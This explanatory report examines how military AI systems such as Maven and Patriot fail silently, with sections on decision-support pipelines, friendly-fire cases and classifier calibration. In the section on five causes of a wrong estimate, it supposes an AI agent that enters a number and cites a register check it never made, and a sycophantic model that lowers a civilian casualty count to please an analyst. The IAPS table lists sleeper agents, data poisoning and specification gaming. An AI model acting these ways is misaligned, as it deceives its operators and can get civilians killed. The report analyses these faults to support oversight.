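# How AI systems fail in military use, and why their operators may not know

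## How militaries use AI and how its faults stay hidden

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph or predicting when an engine will fail. Some of this software steers drones, but much of it only handles information, such as by finding objects in images, combining reports from many sensors, proposing targets and drafting documents. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. The count appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

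A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends targets or actions, while a human formally decides. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Pentagon strategy documents give AI a supporting role and leave decisions to military leaders. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), doubt that this protects human judgement as well as it seems to. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, and they think policymakers have neglected these systems because a human still makes the decision. They argue that the software has already narrowed the choice by that point. For example, a commander who picks from a ranked list does not see the sites the software left out.

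### Where AI enters a military decision

The work usually begins with object recognition. A model, a program that has learned patterns from examples, searches satellite photographs or drone video and attaches labels such as "truck" or "launcher". Other software then combines these labels with other information about the same place. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine an operation in which the system draws on intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' social-media posts about unusual movement. It then ranks the candidate targets and lists each one's confidence level, sources and collateral-damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian buildings.

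When an analyst selects a target, the system proposes courses of action that pair aircraft with munitions. In the imagined operation, the target prepares to move, and the analyst asks for new options that use only nearby forces. The available munition has a larger blast radius, so the estimate changes. The commander and a military lawyer must weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians.

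Militaries use AI for drafting throughout their work. The tool is often a large language model, which is trained on text and produces fluent answers, or an AI agent, which is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. An Army team built an agent that cut the time needed to write a spot report, a short notice of an event, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, another tool gives the commander a summary of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds. An official there said four to five people used to spend hours on it, but nobody has independently verified the time saved, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*.

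Each step passes on less information than it received. A photograph becomes a label, the label becomes a line in a list, and the line becomes a sentence in a briefing. An early mistake can therefore reach the commander looking just like a correct finding, without the blurred photograph that might have raised a doubt.

### The Maven Smart System and GenAI.mil

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to detect and identify objects in imagery and video. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. The government owns it, and Palantir, a US data-analytics company, builds it. Military Times reported in March 2026 that Maven combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranked targets by importance inside the system and drafted a legal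 justification for each strike. Maven's object recognition was less accurate than human analysts, according to the Pentagon's own figures.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, told a conference that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, began on 28 February. Defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about one every four minutes. These figures come from officials who were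 praising the system. They include no error rate and do not separate the targets the software proposed from those analysts had already found.

NATO bought Maven in 2025 and declared it fully operational in June 2026, but Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, according to *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, Polish broadcaster TVN24's account of Reuters reporting. Within the Pentagon, Maven has spread from targeting to logistics, readiness and budget data. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reported Stanley as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. This presumably saves time, but it also removes separate systems whose answers might have disagreed with Maven's.

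GenAI.mil is a web platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, approved for sensitive but unclassified material, and the Pentagon announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and about 500,000 did so nearly every day, according to Mazol's figures in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) covers the same days, but its weekly figure is higher than Mazol's total for all users to date. One of the two figures may count accounts or visits. Mazol also said the department would put such models on its secret and top-secret networks. Staff deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents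 in the platform's first six months, by the Department of War's count.

*Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), an official account of the launch of GenAI.mil, reports that the tool displays a reminder to double-check everything it provides. Because the reminder applies equally to every answer, it does little to help users find the wrong ones. The same account quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's instruction that everyone should build the tool into their work immediately.

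### Five causes of one wrong number

In a hypothetical case, an analyst asks a decision-support system for a collateral-damage estimate before a strike on an ammunition store. Four houses stand inside the blast radius, five people sleep in each, and the munition would kill about 60% of the people within that radius. The correct estimate is 4 × 5 × 0.6 = 12 deaths, but the system returns 3 because it has counted only 5 of the 20 residents. The commander approves the strike, but would have refused it if the estimate had been correct.

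Poor performance means errors that a system makes under the conditions at hand, without an opponent causing them. For example, the image model finds only one of four houses when there is haze over the site, because it was trained on photographs taken in clear weather. This difference between the conditions of training and use is called a distribution shift, and training on hazy photographs would help. Poor performance also includes hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact, and errors from outdated records.

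Hacking, in the broad sense, is error that an opponent causes on purpose, either by breaking into the system or by feeding it false material. For example, the enemy wants the attacker to kill civilians in front of cameras, so it posts forged messages in which three of the four families say they have left. The image model now finds every house, but the estimate is still 3. More training on haze would not help, and the staff need a way to verify who wrote the messages.

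Bias is error in the same direction for a particular group of people or kind of place. The system estimates the number of residents by counting mobile phones, but in this poor district twenty people share five phones, so its estimate is too low, as are its estimates for other poor districts. One strike would not reveal the pattern, because any single estimate can be wrong. Somebody has to compare estimates with real populations across many districts and then change the counting method.

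Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Suppose an analyst tells a language model that a group of houses is probably empty by now and asks it to confirm this. The evidence is mixed, and the model estimates 5 residents, when it would have estimated 20 in response to a neutral question. Staff could leave the analyst's expectation out of the question, or ask twice with opposite slants and compare the answers.

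Deception is output that systematically misleads people about what a system did, knows or will do; the term does not imply that the system is conscious. Suppose an AI agent is told to check a population register for the number of residents. The register does not respond, and the agent enters 5 and cites the register as its source. A single false statement like this might be an ordinary hallucination, but an agent that regularly reports checks it never made is deceptive. If asked whether it made the check, the agent may repeat the false statement. A log that records every query independently of the agent would expose the false statement.

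The commander sees a 3 each time. If the staff discover the error and retrain the image model, they will fix the problem with haze but not the forged messages, the shared phones, the leading question or the unanswered query.

### Silent failure

When a gun jams, the gunner knows at once that it has failed. AI software can also fail in obvious ways. When a server goes down, the screen stays blank and people find another way to do the job. But the mistaken estimate of 3 looks just like a correct one. It is a silent failure, meaning a fault that gives the operator no sign that anything is wrong. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an AI system or acts on its output, from the analyst to the commander.

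Browne and Bailey (2025) similarly write in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, whereas an AI model may do very well on material that resembles its training data and then falter without warning in a new environment. Operators therefore cannot conclude from a month of good results that the next answer is sound unless they know that conditions have stayed the same.

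### Who does not know

Some people are better placed than others to notice a failure. The analyst has the best chance of catching the wrong estimate, since anyone who opens a clear photograph can count four houses. But checking takes time, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. Automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it, makes a check even less likely.

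The commander usually receives a finished product. The commander cannot tell from a "3" in a briefing that someone asked a leading question or that a query went unanswered, and may not know that a language model wrote the paragraph.

The Pentagon, as the buyer, knows a system mainly through tests and contract documents. It could demand error rates for haze or for poor districts, but it needs staff to do so. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports GAO findings that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 measures in the department's plan remained incomplete in April. After the department renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*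 that Pentagon spokespersons had declined in November to confirm who directs the Maven programme. All this makes it less likely that anyone in the department has a full account of Maven's faults, though it doesn't prove that testers have neglected the system.

The developer knows the code and the training data but may know little about how the system is used. A Palantir executive, Louis Mosley, told Reuters that customers decide whether company staff help run Maven and that it can work without them, according to TVN24. This gives customers control, but it also means Palantir may never hear of a wrong estimate. Browne and Bailey point out that the inner logic of many models is opaque even to the people who built them. Developers do increasingly work among the users, however. Specialists on Transportation Command's operations floor built about 33 tools in the first two weeks of the Iran war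 and had 24 hours to produce a first working version of each.

Each of these parties learns what the others know only if someone tells them. An analyst who notices the system's trouble with haze and corrects the estimate by hand prevents a bad strike, but the buyer still believes that the system works.

### The IAPS catalogue of failure modes

Rosen and Anderson-Samways divide the ways in which decision-support systems fail into technical and institutional ones.

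| Type | Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: adversarial compromise | Data poisoning | An opponent corrupts the training data, and the model learns subtly wrong behaviour |
| | Adversarial manipulation | An opponent supplies misleading input during operations, such as false sensor data |
| | Sleeper agents | Someone alters a model so that it behaves normally in tests and acts against its operators when a trigger appears |
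| Technical: misalignment | Specification gaming | Training rewards a slightly wrong objective, such as choosing targets that are easy to confirm over valuable ones |
| | Goal misgeneralisation | A sound objective carries over badly to new conditions, such as an enemy with irregular tactics |
| | Sycophantic behaviours | The system gives operators the assessment they want, such as a low collateral-damage estimate |
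| | Escalation risk | The system keeps recommending escalation because it gives too little weight to political consequences |
| Institutional: cognitive biases | Automation bias | Operators trust the output too much and check it less |
| | Confirmation bias | Operators accept output that fits what they already expected |
| | Cognitive offloading | Operators leave the active reasoning to the system |
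| Institutional: deskilling | Deskilling | Operators lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves |

The technical entries describe behaviours that researchers have observed in experiments on advanced AI models. The memo claims only that these behaviours "could plausibly" affect military systems, not that they have done so in the field. It uses the catalogue to derive proposals on accountability, testing and procurement. The catalogue divides the subject differently from the five kinds of failure above. The only biases it lists are those of human operators, so it has no entry for the undercounted poor district, and it also has none for a model that fails in haze. The institutional entries matter because they describe why people fail to catch errors, whatever caused them.

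### How strong the evidence is

An official inquiry is usually the best source on a single event, because investigators can read logs and question the people involved. But armed forces often investigate themselves and may publish only part of what they find.

Press accounts from unnamed officials cover events that no inquiry has described, but readers cannot judge what the officials knew or why they spoke. A second news story adds little evidence if it only repeats the first. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, about a false intelligence report on a Chinese ship, relays what sources told CNN, so the two outlets provide only one account. A single article can also mix evidence of very different quality. Military Times's article on the bombing of an Iranian school drew on CNN's sources, who had heard preliminary findings; former officials who had spoken to another outlet; and the director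 of a Ukrainian drone company, who had no inside knowledge of the strike.

Tests have the advantage that other people can repeat them. A test can establish that a model fails under stated conditions and how often, but the failure rate in war may be quite different, since the model, the data and the users may all have changed. Simulations are further removed from war than tests are. When researchers have language models play out a nuclear crisis, they learn what the models recommend in a game, not what a commander would do with the recommendation. Because developers and officials have an interest in reporting success, their admissions of fault deserve more trust than their claims of success.

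A silent failure is recorded only if somebody eventually notices it, so even with better sources, nobody could tell from the known cases how often such failures happen.

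## The Patriot missile system's friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

Some failures are hard to overlook because they bring down friendly aircraft. Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. Each Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people.

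The first aircraft was a British Tornado with a crew of two, returning to Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, injuring nobody. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, writes that the pilot destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* mentions only a radar. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18C near Karbala. White had written in his last e-mail home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003).

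Engineers wrote Patriot's classification rules by hand, whereas Maven's image recognition used machine learning. But Patriot's crews were in much the same position as Maven's users, since both received a label from a computer and had little time to check it. Ding argues that accidents with older military software are a good guide to the risks of military AI, which will also be software built mostly by contractors, although AI will bring new risks too. Patriot was easier to check than Maven in one respect, because before the war an engineer could have read the rule that later misclassified the Tornado.

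### From radar track to launch

The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar began to track the Tornado, which had just started to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base. The aircraft's movement met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

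A working transponder would still have saved the aircraft. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a battery sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery sent the encrypted signal, Mode 4, and received no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery did not have its codes loaded. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power would presumably not have answered a Mode 1 signal either.

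The crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They could not tell from the symbol that the criteria were broad enough to fit a landing aircraft, or that the missing reply might mean a broken transponder. They also lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

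The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They launched a missile, which killed both of the Tornado's airmen instantly. The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Neither crew knew that its equipment was misleading it. The airmen could have followed a procedure for flying with a failed IFF if they had known that theirs had failed.

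### The order to bring launchers to ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, led a study of Patriot crews after the war. He writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, but put their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker then detected the F/A-18. The new safeguard failed because the director either did not know about the automatic setting or forgot it under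 pressure.

US Central Command, which ran the war, published much less about this case. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that it took more than 20 months to release its findings. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official summary states that two batteries misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures, but it does not explain the misidentification. Hawley, by contrast, believes the launch crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. The two versions may be reconciled by Ding's account that Patriot radars close together could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. The F/A-18 itself may therefore have caused the track that led to its destruction.

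### Two errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, set up a task force on Patriot's performance in the war. The task force's full report is classified, but the published summary calls Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of the engagements were successes and one was a probable success.

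Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with about 60 Patriot units. The task force estimated that Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill somebody. Suppose the system misclassifies one friendly observation in a million, a rate invented for illustration. Two million observations would then add two false missile labels to the nine correct ones, making about 18% (2 ÷ 11) of the missile labels wrong. This matches the actual share of Patriot's engagements that were friendly fire, which Hawley (2008) puts at 18% in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*. Ding gets 25%, or three out of 12, because he also counts the F-16 incident.

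A crew could therefore have had good reason to doubt a missile symbol even if the system was almost always right about friendly aircraft. The anti-radiation label was even less reliable: all nine real targets were ballistic missiles, so on these figures the Tornado was the only supposed anti-radiation missile that Patriot engaged.

The task force identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had made sure it was robustly fixed. Air-defence systems did not share and combine their data nearly as well as people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The task force wanted operators to have more control.

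### How crews learned to trust the system

Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the traffic is more varied and misidentification is more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. But crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to regard it as a success. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

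After 1991, according to Hawley, the Army also cut training and staffed Patriot with less experienced crews. The Army's board of inquiry later complained that training consisted largely of "rote drills". Crews qualified by carrying out procedures correctly and had little practice in deciding when the computer might be wrong. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the engagement, and did so based on a false identification. They see this as automation bias. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

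The job would have been difficult even with better training. A general described it to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can stay alert through long uneventful periods and then intervene reliably.

Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he reports that one of the Army's investigators told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. His account therefore vindicates him, and some of it rests on private conversations. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

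### The machine, the crew and the organisation

Patriot's computer applied its rules correctly when it classified the Tornado as a missile, but they were bad rules for a war in which nearly everything in the air was friendly. The malfunction was in the Tornado's transponder. The false track before the F/A-18 shootdown, by contrast, was a technical fault in the Patriot system itself.

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", and nobody faced discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this unfair and attributes it to hindsight. The director's order did have an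 effect he had not intended, but the arrangement of automatic mode and standby launchers made that mistake easy.

Most of the failures were organisational. Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its transponder, but the British board listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors. Five others concerned Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement, training, isolation and IFF procedures. The remaining two were misleading instructions to aircrew and flight routes that planners drew up without regard to where the batteries could fire.

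Ding looks further back, to how the Pentagon bought the system. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor covered it in operator training. He blames a "waterfall" process, in which the contractor, Raytheon, nearly finished the design before soldiers could try it, and by then changes were expensive.

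Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have done much, since they had so little time and information with which to overrule the computer. This is compatible with the British finding that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the crew could have waited without working out what the object was. But if it had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have destroyed their radar and killed them while they waited. To judge that risk, they needed to know how often the label was false, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

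### The Navy's Aegis system

Like Patriot, the US Navy's ship-based air-defence system, Aegis, can identify a target and fire without human action, though a person can stop the engagement. Kahn and colleagues compared the two systems to find out how much depends on the organisation that uses them.

The Navy prefers to have people make decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may not be working properly and recommends sending aircraft to investigate a contact that does not reply. The Patriot crew in Kuwait needed the same caution about IFF. But the manual adds that if time is short, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy, so a Navy crew with one minute to decide might well have fired on the Tornado too.

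Distrusting the machine can also lead to disaster. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported a descending military aircraft. Kahn and colleagues conclude that Aegis worked correctly and that the crew misread it under extreme stress.

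Ding thinks this puts too little blame on the designers. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on paper. An engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. By one reconstruction, Aegis also changed the airliner's track number without alerting the crew, so when they asked for data under the old number, they received correct data about a different aircraft, a US Navy plane landing on a carrier.

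The comparison does not show which approach is safer, because the two systems do different jobs and there have been few disasters. A Navy cruiser also shot down an American F/A-18F during the carrier Truman's 2024–25 deployment to the Middle East, as TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports.

### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles during the invasion. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule largely removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017, so a lack of further shootdowns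 would not prove that the system or its crews had improved.

The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

The US Army upgraded Patriot's software, adjusted its displays and added oversight of decisions to fire. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong. But he wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other posts before they had mastered the job. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events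 departed from the script.

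## Project Maven and image recognition outside its training conditions

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels to pictures. It derives its criteria from examples, whereas engineers wrote the criteria for Patriot's computer by hand. The classifier stores its criteria as millions of numbers, which a person cannot read as rules. People can find out where it fails only by testing it, and they can infer little from a good result about how it will do on pictures unlike those in the test.

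### How a classifier learns

Suppose a team wants software that finds missile launchers in drone video. People first label each vehicle in thousands of pictures as a launcher, a truck or a tank. To the computer, a picture is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The classifier multiplies and adds these numbers in many stages, using adjustable weights, to produce one score for each label. The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. After each batch of pictures, the training procedure compares the scores with the human labels and shifts the weights slightly to raise the scores of the correct labels. Over many rounds, the weights come to reflect whatever patterns separate launchers from trucks and tanks in these pictures.

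An image classifier may learn patterns that a person would not have chosen. If most launchers in the training pictures stood on sand and most trucks on roads, the classifier will probably learn to treat sand as evidence of a launcher. It can then do very well on new pictures from the same place but label a truck on a beach as a launcher.

The last step turns the scores into percentages. The usual formula, softmax, gives each label the share e^s ÷ (the sum of e^s over all labels), where s is the label's score. With scores of 4 for launcher, 1 for truck and 0 for tank, the values of e^s are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, so the display shows "launcher, 94%" (54.6 ÷ 58.3). The formula only compares the labels with each other and doesn't measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training set. A milk tanker is none of the three, but its percentages must still add up to 100. If its long cylinder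 produces the same scores as a launcher, the operator sees the same 94%.

A distribution shift can therefore lower accuracy without changing the stated confidence. A launcher has a distinctive outline from the side, but from directly above it may be little more than a rectangle. Snow hides edges and markings, and camouflage netting breaks up the outline. Suppose snow lowers all three scores by 1, to 3, 0 and −1. The percentages do not change, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In practice, confidence often falls somewhat on unfamiliar pictures, but it is not guaranteed to fall as far as accuracy does. And if the software misses a vehicle altogether, the operator sees no percentage to question.

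Camouflage is a routine problem for automatic targeting at the front in Ukraine, even without decoys. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company makes semi-autonomous drones there, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives, when targets are in the open. His figure is an estimate rather than a measurement, but he sells such drones and has no obvious reason to understate what they can do.

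### The Air Force's test of 2021

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well when conditions were perfect. Its first data came from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. When it was then given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time. Simpson was more worried that the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and he blamed the people who had given it the wrong training data.

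The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from the test how much of the drop came from the angle. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that algorithms become brittle when their training data contain too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can deal with this by filming more streets, but the Air Force can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side, and it may have many overhead images and very few from other angles. Researchers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic pictures generated from real ones. These help if they are realistic, but any systematic difference from real missiles is another distribution shift.

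The 25% and 90% figures may not measure the same thing, so the difference between them may not show how overconfident the program was. The 25% could be the share of the missiles that the program found, or the share of its detections that were correct. The 90% could be the average confidence of those detections, or the share of them above some threshold. If there were 100 missiles and the program made 27 detections, 25 of them correct, it would have found only 25% of the missiles, but about 93% of its detections would have been right, and a stated confidence of 90% would have been justified. Simpson's phrase "confidently wrong" suggests that he meant something worse. Defense One does not give the number of images or define either figure, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is correct. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes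 a test, with no sign that any unit used the program in operations.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a recogniser is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 labels that it marks "90%" are correct. Engineers often summarise the mismatch in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They take N labels whose correctness they know and sort them into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each bin b they count the labels, n_b, and compare the share that were right, accuracy_b, with the average stated confidence, confidence_b. Then they add up the gaps and give more weight to the fuller bins:

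ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Take a recogniser that labels 100 vehicles in clear weather and another 100 in snow, with the same stated confidence both times.

| Average stated confidence | Labels | Right in clear weather | Right in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 (90%) | 36 (60%) |
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 18 (45%) |

In clear weather both gaps are zero, so the ECE is 0. In snow the ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.24, so stated confidence is off by 24 percentage points on average. Accuracy has fallen from 78% to 54%, but the percentages on the operator's screen look the same as before. If Simpson's two figures described the same set of labels, and all those labels fell into one bin, the ECE would be |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65.

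A recogniser with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can be inaccurate. A program that is right 25% of the time and always displays 25% confidence has an ECE of zero. It would still be safer than an equally accurate program that displays 90%, because the operator would know to check every label.

Averaging can also hide poor calibration in particular conditions. Suppose a test set contains 100 clear and 100 snowy pictures, and the recogniser gives every label a confidence of 80%. It labels 95 of the clear pictures and 65 of the snowy ones correctly. That is 160 out of 200, or 80%, so the ECE is zero. A unit that deploys in snow would get a recogniser that is overconfident by 15 percentage points and a test report that shows perfect calibration. To find the fault, testers would have to calculate the error separately for snow and for every other condition they expect to matter.

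They also need to know the true labels. Testers know where the missiles are, but a unit at war may find out late or never, so it usually has to rely on figures from before deployment. The Pentagon's traditional technology readiness scale runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operations. Browne and Bailey point out that a model might reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. One successful demonstration in the desert is weak evidence that a model will work in the jungle. Engineers can add separate checks for unfamiliar pictures, since the confidence percentage does not serve that purpose.

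### Why most alerts can be false

Image recognition software can mislead its operators if the mix of objects differs from that in training, even when every picture looks like those in training. Suppose drones film 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. The software detects 90% of the launchers and raises a false alarm for 5% of everything else. This gives 100 × 0.9 = 90 true detections and 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false ones. Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%, are right.

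The same software could have looked excellent in a test. Launchers are rare, so to get enough examples, developers may well build a test set of 1,000 launchers and 1,000 other objects. On that set the software produces 900 true detections and 50 false ones, so 95% of its alerts are right. If its stated confidence reflects this result, it will show about 95% confidence in the field, where only 15% of its alerts are right. The software recognises each kind of object as well as it did in the test, but its alerts are less reliable because launchers now make up one in a hundred objects instead of one in two. Patriot's crews faced a similar problem in 2003, when real enemy missiles were very rare among the objects on their radar.

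The software is still useful. If an analyst spends two minutes on each object, checking all 10,000 takes about 333 hours. Checking only the 585 alerts takes less than 20, and those alerts include 90 of the 100 launchers. The software becomes dangerous when somebody treats an alert as a confirmed finding, because there is no time to check it or because the label has reached the next office without its picture.

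Now suppose that it snows and the detection rate falls from 90% to 30%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The software finds 30 launchers and misses 70, up from 10. But it still raises 525 alerts, only about 10% fewer than before, because 495 of them are false alarms and that number hasn't changed. An operator who watches the number of alerts would hardly notice the difference.

### What is known about Maven's accuracy

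Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times later repeated. Maven therefore made about two and a half times as many errors as the analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

The figures leave out much that a commander would need. They do not separate missed objects from false alarms, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of Maven's alerts were right. They also omit Maven's stated confidence, so its calibration is unknown. There is no accuracy figure for analysts working with Maven, although the Pentagon says that is how it is used. An analyst and Maven can find more together than either does alone, if the analyst keeps looking at the pictures and not just at the alerts. But fog is likely to hamper both at once.

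The journalist Katrina Manson writes in her 2026 book on Project Maven that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays these figures from The Intercept's account of the book. The 30% figure is for difficult conditions, while the 60% figure is an overall average, so they don't show that accuracy doubled. In difficult conditions, both the early models and those in the 2024 data scored below 30%, though the tests may have differed.

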